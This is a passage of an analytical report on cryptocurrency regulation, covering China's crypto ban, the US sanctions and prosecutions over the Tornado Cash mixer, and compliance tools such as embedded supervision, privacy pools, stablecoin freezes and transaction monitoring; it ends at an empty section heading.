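In August 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that Binance's users in China had traded 90 billion dollars of cryptocurrency-related assets in one month. This made China the exchange's largest market, with 20 per cent of worldwide volume excluding some very large traders, according to Inquirer Business' *Binance did monthly transactions worth $90B in banned China market* (2023). Kirui's *Binance Defies China's Crypto Ban, Records $90B Monthly Trading Volume* (2023) adds that the exchange had 5.6 million users there.

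The newspaper relied on internal figures and on current and former employees. Coinspeaker's *Binance Denies that Chinese Users Traded $90 Billion Despite China's Ban* (2023) reports that Binance denied the story and said it did not do business in China. The company had a reason to deny it, since serving Chinese residents is illegal. But trading volume exaggerates the money involved, because someone who trades the same coins ten times adds to the total each time.

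Demand probably persists partly because cryptocurrency offers a way round China's limits on how much money residents may move abroad. The *IMF-FSB Synthesis Paper* (Ismail, Cabedo and colleagues, 2023) reports that trading volumes are higher in countries with tighter capital controls. Nobody has a good estimate of how much Chinese residents would have traded without the ban, so these figures show that trading continues despite the ban, but not how much the ban has reduced it.

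The ban did not end fraud either. Caixin Global's *China Reinforces Crypto Ban, Maps Rules for Real-World Asset Tokens* (2026) describes a platform, DGCX, that allegedly used the stablecoin Tether to defraud about 2 million investors of 13 billion yuan ($1.9 billion).

### Ban, contain or regulate

Aquilina, Frost and Schrimpf (2023) set out three options for governments in *Addressing the risks in crypto*. They wrote it for the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, a few weeks after the exchange FTX collapsed.

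- Ban: prohibit some or all crypto activities. If this worked, it would remove the harm, along with any useful innovation. But activity can move abroad, and investors may switch to something similar that the rules do not cover.
- Contain: let crypto continue but cut its links with banks and the wider economy. Some money will probably still get through, and investors inside the market remain exposed to fraud.
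- Regulate: apply the rules that already govern similar financial services. This requires someone to regulate, and the economists suggest starting with whoever has actual control of a DeFi service.

Governments can combine these options. China's 2013 rules were essentially containment, and the government moved to a ban in stages when those rules did not stop trading from growing.

Most other large economies have chosen regulation. *The financialisation of Crypto* (Arner, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2024) groups the European Union, Britain, Japan and several others as adopting broadly similar rules, and treats China as the main example of prohibition. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators, also prefer regulation. Their joint paper, by Ismail and colleagues, makes regulation the baseline for every country and allows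 for extra restrictions where the risks are higher. Unchained, a crypto news site, quotes the paper's warning that a ban is "not an 'easy option'", because blanket bans are costly, hard to enforce and liable to push activity into other countries. *Blanket crypto ban hard to implement* (Kundu, 2023) reported that such bans also give people more reason to evade the rules.

### The case for prohibition

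Hilary Allen, a law professor at American University in Washington, thinks governments should consider banning DeFi, or should at least make developers show that a product is safe and useful before they launch it. She compares DeFi to shadow banking, the bank-like business outside bank regulation that helped cause the 2008 financial crisis. Like shadow banking, DeFi depends on heavy borrowing and is vulnerable to runs. Its automatic forced sales can also deepen a crisis, whereas a human lender might choose to wait. In her view, DeFi offers little in return for these risks because it is inefficient and not really decentralised.

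Prior approval has an advantage over ordinary regulation. Normally a regulator has to find and prove a problem, and many people may have invested by then. Under prior approval, the developer has to produce the evidence, and delay harms the developer rather than the public.

A related argument is that regulation makes crypto look respectable. Customers may treat a licence as an official endorsement, invest more, and expect the government to compensate them if the market collapses. Aquilina and colleagues accept that containment avoids giving crypto a "seal of approval". They also cite the economists Cecchetti and Schoenholtz on the idea that crypto would fade away if governments isolated it. China's ban is not a test of this idea, because crypto could still grow in many other countries.

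The legitimacy argument is weaker where people invest despite the ban. The 2 million alleged victims of DGCX had no licensed exchange to use, and under Chinese law they had to bear their losses from trades that a court declared void. A regulator can at least require an exchange to keep customers' money separate from its own.

Prior approval is harder to enforce, since anyone can publish a smart contract without asking. But Aquilina and colleagues point out that most newcomers first buy a stablecoin through a centralised platform, and that mass adoption would be inconceivable without such platforms. A regulator could therefore forbid exchanges and websites from offering access to unapproved services. This would probably keep most ordinary savers from using those services, though it wouldn't stop experts. It would achieve much of what Allen wants if the regulator were willing to approve good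 applications. China's 2026 notice technically allows companies to seek approval for issuing tokens abroad, but Liao and colleagues consider ordinary commercial projects highly unlikely to get it.

### How far one country can go

A national ban works best on businesses that need a bank account or an office. China drove its large exchanges out, and its banks cannot lawfully hold crypto as collateral or serve crypto companies. Ismail and colleagues note that falling crypto prices led one US bank with crypto clients to close and may have contributed to the failure of another. China's rules guard against such losses, though containment alone could have done so without banning mining or exchanges.

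Enforcement also took substantial resources. The 2021 notice involved ten national bodies and every provincial government, and called for authorities to track mining and trading "throughout the process". China already filtered the internet and controlled payments across its borders. A country without those powers would have to establish them first, and its citizens might reasonably object more to those powers than to cryptocurrency.

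China could not have stopped Bitcoin itself through domestic enforcement. Bitcoin's software adjusts the difficulty of mining about every two weeks, so when Chinese machines went offline, mining became easier and the remaining miners earned more. The higher earnings attracted new machines in other countries. Worldwide hashrate fell to a low of 57 EH/s on 27 June 2021 and reached a record 248 EH/s in February 2022.

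A national ban affects smart contracts even less. A Chinese resident with a wallet and a VPN can use the same DeFi services as anyone else, and programmers abroad can keep writing new ones. The US government later tried to act against a set of smart contracts directly by sanctioning the mixer Tornado Cash.

Mining is much easier to disperse than frontier AI training. Mining machines work independently, so an owner can scatter them across small sites with spare power, whereas the chips in a frontier training run have to exchange data constantly. China's difficulty in finding miners is therefore weak evidence that a government would fail to find a large AI data centre. The movement of miners to the United States and Kazakhstan is more relevant, because AI companies could also move to countries without a ban.

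## The US sanctions on Tornado Cash

In August 2022, the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a mixer on the Ethereum blockchain. A mixer breaks the visible link between the sender and the receiver of cryptocurrency. Unlike China's ban, the sanctions targeted smart contracts directly, although nobody could change or remove Tornado Cash's main contracts, not even the people who wrote them.

### How the mixer works

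Because Ethereum's ledger is public, anyone who learns who owns an address can look up the owner's other payments. Honest users also have reason to dislike this. *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024), a federal appeals ruling on the sanctions, describes a man who used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine's war effort because he feared Russian hackers would trace the gift to him.

A user first chooses a pool, which is a smart contract that accepts deposits of one fixed size, such as 0.1, 1, 10 or 100 ether. If sizes varied, an observer could match a deposit of 37.2 ether to a withdrawal of 37.2 ether. The user's software then picks two random numbers, $k$ and $r$, which together form a secret note. It sends the deposit along with a commitment

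$$C = H(k, r)$$

where $H$ is a hash function, a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. The pool adds $C$ to a public list.

To withdraw, the user publishes $H(k)$ and a zero-knowledge proof, which is a cryptographic way to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. This proof shows that the user knows a $k$ and an $r$ whose commitment is on the list, and that $H(k)$ comes from the same $k$. The contract checks the proof and pays a new address. It also records $H(k)$ and rejects any later withdrawal with the same value, so each note works only once. Observers can tell that one of the depositors has withdrawn, but not which one.

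A user's privacy therefore depends on how many other people have deposited. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a staff report from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, gives the example of a thousand people who each deposit one ether. An observer with no other clues then has a one in a thousand chance of matching a withdrawal to the right person. If only one person has deposited, there is no privacy.

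Ethereum charges a fee for every transaction, and a new address has no ether to pay it. If the user sent ether from an old address, the ledger would link the two addresses. A third party called a relayer can instead submit the withdrawal, pay the fee and keep a commission. The relayer cannot divert the money, because the proof is valid only for the address the user chose.

Roman Storm, Alexey Pertsev, Roman Semenov and other developers launched Tornado Cash in 2019. At first they could update the pools. In 2020 they gave up that power in a public ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, which made at least twenty contracts permanent. They later added an adjustable registry of relayers and a token, TORN, whose holders can vote on some features. The registry takes a fee from most relayed withdrawals and pays it to holders who lock up their tokens. This income became important when prosecutors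 argued that Tornado Cash was a business.

### What the Treasury alleged

The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022) alleged that the mixer had laundered more than $7 billion since 2019. This included over $455 million that the Lazarus Group, a North Korean state hacking group, had stolen in the largest known cryptocurrency theft at the time. The department also said that criminals had put at least $96 million from one theft that summer and at least $7.8 million from another through the mixer.

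These three sums add up to about 559 million dollars, so the announcement left most of the 7 billion unexplained. Dutch prosecutors, whose case against Pertsev covered nearly the same period, put the criminal money at 1.2 billion dollars. The Treasury's figure was probably far too high, though the Dutch figure is still large.

Brian Nelson, the Treasury official in charge, said Tornado Cash had "repeatedly failed to impose effective controls" against laundering. The sanctions prohibited Americans from transacting with the website or with 37 listed smart contracts, including the permanent ones. In November 2022 the Treasury replaced the listing with one describing Tornado Cash as an organisation run by its token holders. The Treasury never alleged that North Korea owned or controlled the software.

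The US Treasury Department describes the ultimate goal of sanctions as "a positive change in behavior". Nobody can change how a permanent smart contract behaves, so the sanctions could only work by influencing the people and companies around it.

### Who cut off access

The sanctions took effect through companies and websites that had someone in charge. The main Tornado Cash websites went offline, which left ordinary users without an easy way to reach the pools. GitHub removed the source code that the developers kept there and suspended their accounts. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, froze the USDC held at the sanctioned addresses. Some exchanges blocked transactions involving those addresses.

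The Treasury clarified in September 2022 that Americans could still interact with the open-source code, as long as they did not use it to move money. GitHub then restored the code.

The pools kept running on Ethereum, and a user with some technical skill could still send them instructions directly. The remaining way to stop such a user was to keep the instructions out of the ledger. Ethereum's designers tried to prevent this by making the network censorship resistant. Liberty Street Economics' *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025) defines censorship resistance as unhampered access to the blockchain.

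Several parties handle a transaction before it enters the ledger. Specialists called builders select transactions and assemble them into blocks. Services called relays pass the blocks to a proposer, whom the network picks at random to choose the next block. Before the choice is made, relays disclose only who built each block and how much it pays. Thousands of computers, called nodes, then check that the chosen block follows the rules.

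Brownworth and colleagues tracked builders and proposers until December 2023. Twelve builders made about 79 per cent of all blocks, so refusals by just a few of them could have had a large effect. Yet the share of blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions generally rose after the sanctions. An earlier study by Wahrstätter and others, which the staff report cites, found that sanctioned transactions took only some seconds longer to enter the ledger.

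On 17 August 2023 a Texas trial court ruled that the Treasury could sanction smart contracts, and by the end of the month several large builders had stopped including Tornado Cash transactions. After that, one firm, Titan Builder, handled nearly all the Tornado Cash transactions that the twelve builders processed. The timing suggests that many builders had doubted whether the sanctions applied to them, and that more would have cooperated from the start if the legal rule had been clear.

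Brownworth and colleagues conclude that Ethereum's resistance to censorship is fragile because it came to depend on so few builders. It did come to depend on few builders, but a user who can wait needs only one willing builder. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, so if willing builders make a share $p$ of the blocks, a transaction waits about $12/p$ seconds on average. Titan made 10.6 per cent of blocks, which gives a wait of about two minutes. At 1 per cent the wait would be 20 minutes, which would hardly deter a money launderer. Across all builders, the share of blocks with Tornado Cash transactions fell only slightly after the ruling, and the fall was barely distinguishable from chance. When the economists left out Titan and one other builder, the fall was more than four times as large.

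Proposers cannot see what is in a block before they choose it, but they can avoid builders and relays known to accept sanctioned transactions. Some proposers never proposed a block containing a sanctioned transaction, but the two largest, which together proposed 40 per cent of blocks, proposed such blocks throughout. Higher fees don't explain this, because blocks with Tornado Cash transactions paid 15 to 23 per cent less in priority fees, the tips users add to get faster service. Brownworth and colleagues attribute it to philosophical reasons. Inertia is at least as plausible, because a proposer who doesn't try to avoid such blocks will sometimes propose one.

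The nodes could have rejected these blocks, but this would have split Ethereum into two rival ledgers, and no group of them tried.

### How far use fell, and how much of it came back

The price of TORN fell by about 60 per cent within days of the announcement. Use of the mixer also dropped sharply.

| Weekly average, ether pools | Before the sanctions | After the sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 1,184 | 307 |
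| Withdrawals | 1,093 | 341 |
| New depositing addresses | 297 | 70 |

Brownworth and colleagues estimate that transactions fell by 72 per cent overall. They compared averages before and after 8 August 2022, using data from January 2020 to December 2023. They describe part of this as a difference-in-difference analysis, which normally compares a treated group with an untreated one. However, the sanctions covered pools of every size, so the study had no unaffected mixer for comparison. Cryptocurrency markets were also weak in 2022, and the estimates for transactions do not adjust for that. The sanctions still look like the main cause, because the drop was so large and sudden.

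The amount of money in the pools recovered better than the number of transactions. After a rush of withdrawals, deposits began to build up again. The average balance after the sanctions was higher than before in every pool except the largest, for 100 ether. The economists infer that Tornado Cash remained viable as a privacy tool.

That comparison overstates the recovery. The earlier average includes 2020, when the pools were new and fairly empty, so a pool could exceed that average without regaining its level of August 2022. After the sanctions, weekly withdrawals also outnumbered deposits on average.

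The effect on money laundering is less clear, because the study counts transactions without separating honest users from thieves. Law-abiding Americans had the most reason to leave. Willett points out that North Korean hackers were already under sanctions and could still withdraw their money. But thieves need honest users to hide among, and laundering a large theft requires the large pool, where deposits fell by about 16,000 ether a week. The sanctions probably made it harder to launder hundreds of millions of dollars quickly, but had much less effect on the laundering of small sums.

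### The ruling that nobody owned the contracts

Six users sued the Treasury, with funding from the exchange Coinbase. They lost in a federal trial court in Texas in August 2023 but won on appeal in November 2024. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, decided the case on the meaning of the word "property".

The sanctions law lets the president block "property" in which a foreign person has an interest. Willett, who wrote for the court, reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that an owner can normally keep others out. Nobody can keep anyone out of the permanent pools, so he concluded that they are not property. The Treasury replied that its regulations define property to include contracts and services "of any nature". Willett found that the pools were neither, and that everything on the Treasury's list was also something people can own.

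The court accepted that the Treasury had good reason to worry about money laundering, and suggested that Congress might update the 1977 law. Its ruling covers only smart contracts that nobody controls, and it did not hold that smart contracts are beyond the reach of government. *A Whirlwind of Change*, a commentary by the law firm Paul Hastings, notes that the court left open whether the Treasury could designate Tornado Cash as an entity.

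On 21 March 2025 the Treasury took Tornado Cash off the sanctions list. It cited "novel legal and policy issues", as quoted in Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision*, and did not concede that the listing had been unlawful. The same day, the U.S. Department of Justice told the trial court in its *Notice* (2025) that the case was now moot. The users still wanted a judgment, because without one the Treasury could have listed the contracts again. In April the court held the designation unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing it. Semenov himself remained under sanctions, according to OFAC (2025), the Treasury office that keeps the list.

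The ruling gives developers a reason to surrender control of their contracts. Bloomberg Law's *'Smart Contracts' Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* warns that an upgrade mechanism may bring a contract back within the Treasury's power. This incentive is unfortunate because nobody can repair a contract that cannot be upgraded. Benson, Turksen and Adamyk's *Dark side of decentralised finance* cites an estimate that code exploits and security breaches caused over 90 per cent of DeFi losses in early 2022.

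### The cases against the developers

Dutch police arrested Pertsev two days after the sanctions began. In May 2024 a court convicted him of money laundering and sentenced him to 64 months in prison. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Alexey Pertsev appeals conviction* reported that the conviction covered $1.2 billion laundered between July 2019 and August 2022. The judges found that he had "consciously accepted the significant chance" that deposits came from crime, according to a translation in Blockworks' *Alexey Pertsev found guilty of money laundering, faces 64 months in prison*.

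US prosecutors charged Storm and Semenov in August 2023 with conspiring to launder money, to violate sanctions and to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. They alleged that the founders, besides writing code, paid for the website, promoted the service, stood to profit from it through TORN and knew that the Lazarus Group was using it. They also alleged that the founders announced a filter against sanctioned addresses while agreeing in private that it would not work. In this account, the permanent pools were one component of a business whose operators could have added checks to the parts they still controlled.

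Storm's lawyers argued that making a tool with lawful and unlawful uses is not a crime in itself. Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025) reports that they compared the tool to encrypted messaging and a hammer, and pointed to the developers' attempts to block users from certain places. The developers never held customers' money and could not stop a withdrawal. Treasury guidance from 2019 supported part of this defence, because it treated people who run an anonymising service as money transmitters, but not people who supply anonymising software.

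After nearly a week of deliberation in August 2025, the jury convicted Storm on the money-transmitting charge but could not agree on the other two. Stone (2026), in *Is Tornado Cash Legal in the US Now?*, reports that a court order of August 2026 set a retrial on those charges for 26 April 2027.

Pertsev left pretrial detention in early 2025 to prepare his appeal. By mid-2026 the court had not set a hearing date, and the moderator of a panel on the case hoped for one in 2027. *Can Code Commit a Crime?*, an account of that panel by the advocacy group DeFi Education Fund, reports the arguments of Pertsev's lawyer, Judith de Boer. She says the first court treated the code itself as the launderer, which she compares to blaming a carmaker for a getaway car. She also asks whether a developer who cannot change a contract should be responsible indefinitely for how strangers use it.

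The carmaker comparison works well for someone who publishes a program and walks away, but less well for someone who keeps running the website and earning fees as the stolen money arrives. De Boer's other question is harder to answer. The founders could not stop the pools in 2022, but only because they had chosen in 2020 to give up control. Treating that choice as a complete defence would let any developer escape responsibility by making it early, while treating it as no defence could send a programmer to prison for a crime that somebody commits years later with code he can no longer change. Basing liability on what developers knew and did while they still ran parts of the service would avoid both results. The US charges come closer to this than the Dutch judgment as de Boer describes it.

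### What a halt on DeFi development would need

A moratorium on developing DeFi would have to go further than either the sanctions or the prosecutions. Benson and colleagues note that DeFi has no standard definition, so lawmakers would have to define it and decide whether to prohibit writing the code, publishing it, deploying it or running a website for it.

A ban on writing or publishing code would raise free-speech objections in the United States. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a government licence to publish encryption software. A federal appeals court sided with him in 1999 and treated source code as protected speech. It later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rule before the case finished. In 2001 another appeals court upheld an order that prohibited a magazine from posting a program for copying DVDs.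 The court agreed that code is speech but found that the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed.

A court might allow a narrow ban on publishing a particular harmful program. A halt on all DeFi code would be much harder to defend, because it would cover lending and trading programs that no one has misused. The Tornado Cash users who sued also made a free-speech claim, but they lost it in the trial court and did not appeal on it. Their loss does not help supporters of a moratorium much, because the Treasury had left Americans free to publish and study the code, a freedom that a halt on development would take away.

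Enforcement would be difficult even if the law survived. Bitcoin's inventor published under the name Satoshi Nakamoto, and nobody has established who that was. Benson and colleagues explain that most DeFi wallets require only a password and a list of 12 to 24 random words, with no proof of identity. A developer could write a contract under a false name and deploy it from such a wallet for a small fee. Storm, Pertsev and Semenov were easy to find because they had worked under their own names, and developers would be more careful to hide their identities under a moratorium.

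Copying would undermine the halt further. The Tornado Cash developers had released the code for the pools and the website, so anyone could put up a duplicate. The DVD program likewise remained easy to find after the 2001 ruling. But the first users of a new mixer have no one to hide among, and a new lending service has no money to lend. Attracting users and deposits usually takes publicity, a working website and connections to exchanges, all of which are easier to stop than the code.

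A narrower halt is therefore more realistic. A government could stop exchanges and websites from offering access to new DeFi services, and prohibit identifiable companies from launching or funding them. Some developers would move abroad, as a lawyer for the privacy company Aztec Labs warned at the panel on Pertsev's case. The halt would not affect existing services. Benson and colleagues counted thousands of DeFi projects on more than a hundred blockchains by 2023.

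## Compliance tools built into decentralised finance

A realistic halt to DeFi would mostly affect the companies and websites around it. The alternative is to build compliance checks into the tokens and contracts, and to let supervisors read the ledger directly. Some of these tools already handle real money, while others are only prototypes. Nearly all need an identifiable company or group to issue the coin, vouch for the customer or hold an emergency key, so they work best in the least decentralised parts of DeFi.

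### Reading balances from the ledger

A bank normally compiles data from millions of transactions and reports to its supervisor some time later. In *Embedded supervision* (2019), Raphael Auer, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), proposed that supervisors read the figures from the market's ledger instead.

Suppose a bank holds tokens that represent 40 million dollars of government bonds and 60 million dollars of business loans. Capital rules typically give such bonds a risk weight of zero and the loans a weight of 100 per cent, so the bank has 60 million dollars of risk-weighted assets. With 6 million dollars of capital, its ratio is 10 per cent, above the international minimum of 8 per cent. If the bank swaps 20 million dollars of bonds for loans, the ratio drops to 7.5 per cent. The supervisor's software would show the breach as soon as the trade entered the ledger.

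Continuous reading would also make it harder to improve the accounts temporarily for a reporting date. Auer notes that EU banks calculated one limit on their borrowing from quarter-end snapshots, which gave them a reason to trade around those dates.

Firms don't want rivals to see their trades, so Auer expects the ledger to be encrypted. Each transaction would list the authorities allowed to read it. Cryptographic tools could also show a supervisor a bank's total exposure without revealing its individual trades, although Auer says how far this would work for smart contracts is an open question.

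Unlike in today's DeFi, participants in this market need permission to join, and courts guarantee the link between a token and the bond or house it represents. Auer states that embedded supervision is useful only for transactions that involve regulated intermediaries. The intermediaries' managers would still be responsible for compliance, and would have to report any business they did outside the ledger.

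### When a supervisor can trust the ledger

A ledger is poor evidence if the people who maintain it can profitably rewrite it. In Auer's model, verifiers approve each block and put up capital that they lose if they ever approve a conflicting version. A trader who has lost money on a contract might bribe them to erase it. Nobody can profit from this if

$$\beta N c \le v(s+f)$$

where $N$ is the number of contracts in the block, $c$ is the most that either side can lose on one of them, and $\beta$ is the share still open when the next block arrives. On the right, each of $v$ verifiers stands to lose capital $s$ and a fee $f$. It is enough to check the newest block, because some contracts in older blocks have already settled while the verifiers' capital is still locked up.

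For example, if a block has 100 contracts, 90 per cent of them stay open, and each side of a contract can lose up to 1 million dollars, the verifiers need at least 90 million dollars at stake.

Supervision makes cheating more attractive. A loss may push a bank below its minimum capital and force it to raise new equity, which is usually more expensive than debt, so erasing the loss would save that expense too. If the saving is at most $r$ per contract, the verifiers' stake has to reach $\beta N(c+r)$. In Auer's example, equity costs 6 per cent and debt 2 per cent, so the capital requirement adds 4 cents to every dollar of loss. This raises the necessary stake for the block above to 93.6 million dollars.

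The supervisor could require the extra 3.6 million dollars. It could also read the data immediately but wait before acting on it. As contracts settle, fewer people have a reason to offer bribes, but the verifiers' capital stays locked up. With these numbers, waiting for one more block would be enough.

The condition rules out only fraud that requires rewriting the ledger. Someone can sell a token for a house he doesn't own without doing that, which is why Auer's plan still relies on courts and land registries. The formula also counts only gains and losses on the ledger, so a trader with a large bet on another market might profit from a reversal that looks unprofitable under the formula.

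### What the pilots found

Reading a public blockchain is relatively easy. In 2024 the BIS and the Bank of England built a prototype that compares the stablecoins in circulation with the assets that are supposed to back them. BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Pyxtrial* describes how the software counted the coins every hour for five stablecoins on five blockchains. The data was expected to total only about 120 megabytes a year.

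The assets were much harder to monitor because they are bank deposits and government bonds, which do not appear on the blockchain. Issuers typically report on them fortnightly, monthly or quarterly, so the team used simulated reports and estimated the values between reports. The prototype did not check the quality of the assets or how carefully anyone had valued them. It could detect when an issuer declared too little backing, but not when the declaration was false. The BIS Innovation Hub calls the prototype a proof of concept and wants regulators to require frequent reports in a fixed format.

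The European Commission tested embedded supervision on DeFi. It set aside 250,000 euros for the pilot, according to its *Commission Implementing Decision* (2022), and hired the consultancy IBM Promontory. The Commission's study, *Embedded supervision of decentralized finance* (2025), covers four uses of DeFi and eight services. The consultants wrote software that extracted basic transaction data and gave an accurate overall picture of each service. However, they could not tell who owned the wallets and had no common data standard. One of the services, the insurer Unslashed, shut its website during the project after its developers fell out, according to a summary of the study. The study recommends concentrating on the largest services and pools, which seems sensible given how few supervisors understand both DeFi and ordinary finance.

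Central banks can fill part of the identity gap with data from exchanges. The Bundesbank's *Project Atlas explores economic significance of cryptoassets and DeFi* describes a prototype that combines this data with public ledgers so that officials can judge how much crypto activity matters to the wider economy.

The Bermuda Monetary Authority (2025), the island's financial regulator, started a pilot with four companies to test whether software could block forbidden transactions. One of them was Chainlink, which supplies blockchains with outside data. A token issuer first needed a digital credential proving its legal identity. A fund administrator then reported the reserves, and the contract blocked the creation of new coins if they were too low. Chainlink (2026) announced that the system had blocked non-compliant transactions before they were final, and that alerts arrived 250 to 500 milliseconds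 after a transaction entered the ledger.

These are the suppliers' own results, from test networks where tokens have no value. Nobody had a financial reason to cheat, so the pilot could not test the problem that Auer's condition addresses, but it did show that the parts work together. Blocking worked because a computer can easily check whether a credential exists or whether a reported reserve is above a threshold, though it has far more trouble recognising a money launderer.

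### Credentials and approved wallets

A credential can let a person pass an identity check without giving every website a copy of their passport. A bank or other trusted issuer checks the person's documents once and signs a digital statement of facts such as their date of birth and country. The person's wallet produces a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a valid statement from an approved issuer and that the person meets the requirements, for example being over 18 and living in the EU. The smart contract checks the proof without receiving the person's name or date of birth.

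The issuer must also publish a way to cancel credentials, and the proof must show that the customer's credential is still valid. A customer could still lend or sell a credential to someone else. A contract can limit this by accepting each credential only once, but it can't verify who is using it.

Central banks have tried a related method for payments between countries. In Project Mandala, software translates each country's rules into automated checks and attaches a cryptographic proof of compliance to the payment. The BIS report gives two examples, a loan between Singapore and Malaysia and an investment between South Korea and Australia. A second phase is meant to measure the benefits, so it is too early to know how much time or money the system would save.

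Developers can also build the identity check into a token. An ordinary token moves whenever its owner signs a transfer, but a permissioned token first checks that the recipient's wallet is in a registry of approved wallets and cancels the transfer if it isn't. *A Regulatory Compliance Protocol for Asset Interoperability Between Traditional and Decentralized Finance* (Kim and Hong, 2024) compares the main technical standards. One of them, ERC-3643, lets an issuer verify identities, freeze or retrieve tokens, and limit transfers, but it doesn't monitor for suspicious transactions. Kim and Hong work for a company developing its own compliance protocol, so they have an interest in finding gaps in existing ones.

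A review of recommendations from 15 financial institutions and regulators found that ten called for identity checks and six for the ability to pause trading, but only the EU called for a kill switch that shuts a contract down. Authorities therefore seem to agree much more about checking customers than about emergency powers.

Permissioned tokens have done best where the law already restricts who may buy. BlackRock's tokenised fund of US government debt, which only approved investors can hold, passed 1 billion dollars in March 2025, a year after its launch. Permissioned lending has been less popular. The DeFi lender Aave opened a pool for approved institutions in 2022, but it attracted little money. Those institutions could already borrow from banks, and other users could use Aave's open pools, which required no documents.

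### A privacy pool with 100 deposits

In 2023, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin and four colleagues proposed a kind of mixer called a privacy pool. Like Tornado Cash, it hides which deposit a withdrawal came from, but it also lets users show that their money did not come from a known theft.

Suppose 100 people each deposit one ether, and investigators trace three of the deposits to a theft. An organisation called an association set provider publishes a list of the other 97. An honest user then makes a zero-knowledge proof of three facts:

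- She knows the secret behind one of the 100 deposits in the pool.
- The same deposit is on the list of 97.
- The code she publishes to prevent a second withdrawal comes from that deposit.

The exchange that receives her ether learns that it came from one of the 97 accepted deposits. Without other clues, the exchange has a 1 in 97 chance of guessing which one. The thief doesn't know the secret behind any of those deposits, so he can't produce the proof.

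This works without anyone confiscating the three stolen deposits. In the version that the company 0xbow launched on Ethereum in March 2025, a depositor who isn't on the list can still withdraw the money, but only publicly and to the address it came from, so the thief gains no privacy.

The list has to be right before people withdraw. If investigators discover a fourth stolen deposit after all 97 users have left, they know that one of the 97 withdrawals contained stolen funds but not which one. A waiting period reduces this risk by giving analysts time to trace new deposits, although honest users have to wait too.

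Users want a long list because it hides them better, while exchanges may prefer a strict one. 0xbow initially capped deposits at one ether, which kept out the proceeds of large thefts but also made the pool unsuitable for moving large sums privately.

### Freezing coins and stopping contracts

The most powerful compliance tool in daily use is the stablecoin issuer's ability to freeze coins. The contract behind a coin such as USDT or USDC checks every transfer against a list of blocked addresses. When the issuer adds an address to the list, the coins held there cannot be transferred, even if their owner has never had an account with the issuer. Tether, which issues USDT, can also destroy frozen coins and create replacements for a crime victim.

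According to the compliance company AMLBot, Tether froze about $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2025, while Circle froze about $109 million in USDC. Much of the gap comes from policy, as Tether often acts on a police request, while Circle usually waits for a court order or sanctions. Tether's policy probably freezes more stolen money and also more money belonging to innocent people, but the totals can't confirm this because they don't show how many freezes were justified.

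A freeze works only while the thief holds a coin that its issuer can freeze. In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole about 1.5 billion dollars from the exchange Bybit, almost all of it in ether or similar tokens, which no issuer could freeze in the same way. They then swapped most of it for bitcoin through services that did not check customers. Two months later, Bybit's chief executive reported that investigators could still trace about 69 per cent of the money and had lost track of 28 per cent, while less than 4 per cent was frozen.

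Many DeFi contracts also have an emergency stop. A small group of key holders can call a pause function, which makes the contract reject deposits, withdrawals or trades until someone restarts it. This can save users' money if the group notices an attack in time. A pause can also hurt borrowers, who may be unable to add collateral while prices fall and then lose their deposits when the service reopens. A well-designed pause also stops forced sales and gives borrowers some time after the restart before those sales resume.

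Developers have to decide how long the power to pause a service should last. The trading service Balancer let this power expire for its older pools so that nobody could stop them indefinitely. When a thief exploited a flaw in some of those pools in November 2025, the team could pause only the newer ones, and losses exceeded 100 million dollars.

The people who run a blockchain can sometimes step in even when a contract has no stop function. In May 2025 a thief took about 223 million dollars from Cetus, a trading service on the Sui blockchain. Sui's validators, who approve its transactions, agreed to ignore the thief's addresses and froze about 162 million dollars. That was 73 per cent of the total, a far larger share than was recovered from the Bybit theft. But the validators could freeze anyone else's money in the same way if enough of them agreed, and many people use DeFi to avoid that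 risk.

### Monitoring and false alarms

The risk score that monitoring software gives an address depends on how the software treats mixtures of clean and stolen money. If a wallet with 90 clean ether receives 10 stolen ether, one method marks all 100 as tainted, while another marks each coin as 10 per cent tainted. The first method will flag many innocent people who later receive a payment from that wallet. Under the second, a thief can make the score look harmless by mixing in enough clean money.

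Aldasoro, Frost and colleagues, in *An approach to anti-money laundering compliance for cryptoassets* (2025), suggest that exchanges and banks check such scores before converting cryptocurrency into ordinary money, and refuse coins that are too likely to come from crime. The method doesn't require anyone to control the contracts the coins have passed through. If refusals were common enough, people would have a reason to check a coin's score before accepting it, much as shopkeepers check large banknotes.

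Even accurate monitoring software produces mostly false alarms when illicit transactions are rare. If 1,000 of 1,000,000 transactions are illicit, and the software catches 95 per cent of those but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, it will flag 950 illicit transactions and 9,990 legitimate ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Lawful | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |

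Only 950 of the 10,940 alerts, about 9 per cent, are correct. Catching every illicit transaction would barely change that figure. To make half the alerts correct, the vendor would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to below 0.1 per cent. The assumed crime rate is realistic, because the analytics company Chainalysis estimated that illicit addresses received 0.14 per cent of cryptocurrency volume in 2024, although that is a share of value, not of transactions.

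A second check helps a lot if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. With the same error rates, it would leave about 903 correct alerts and 100 false ones. But two vendors may rely on the same lists of suspicious addresses and make the same mistakes. Mao and colleagues list false alarms among six persistent problems in the field. They also find that it lacks adequate benchmarks for comparing tools, so a buyer can't easily tell whether a product performs like the one in the table.

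Ten thousand false alarms are tolerable if they lead to quick reviews, but not if they freeze people's savings. It makes sense to block access automatically only for clear violations, such as a missing credential, and to have a person review a high risk score before anyone loses access to their money.

### Objections to the tools

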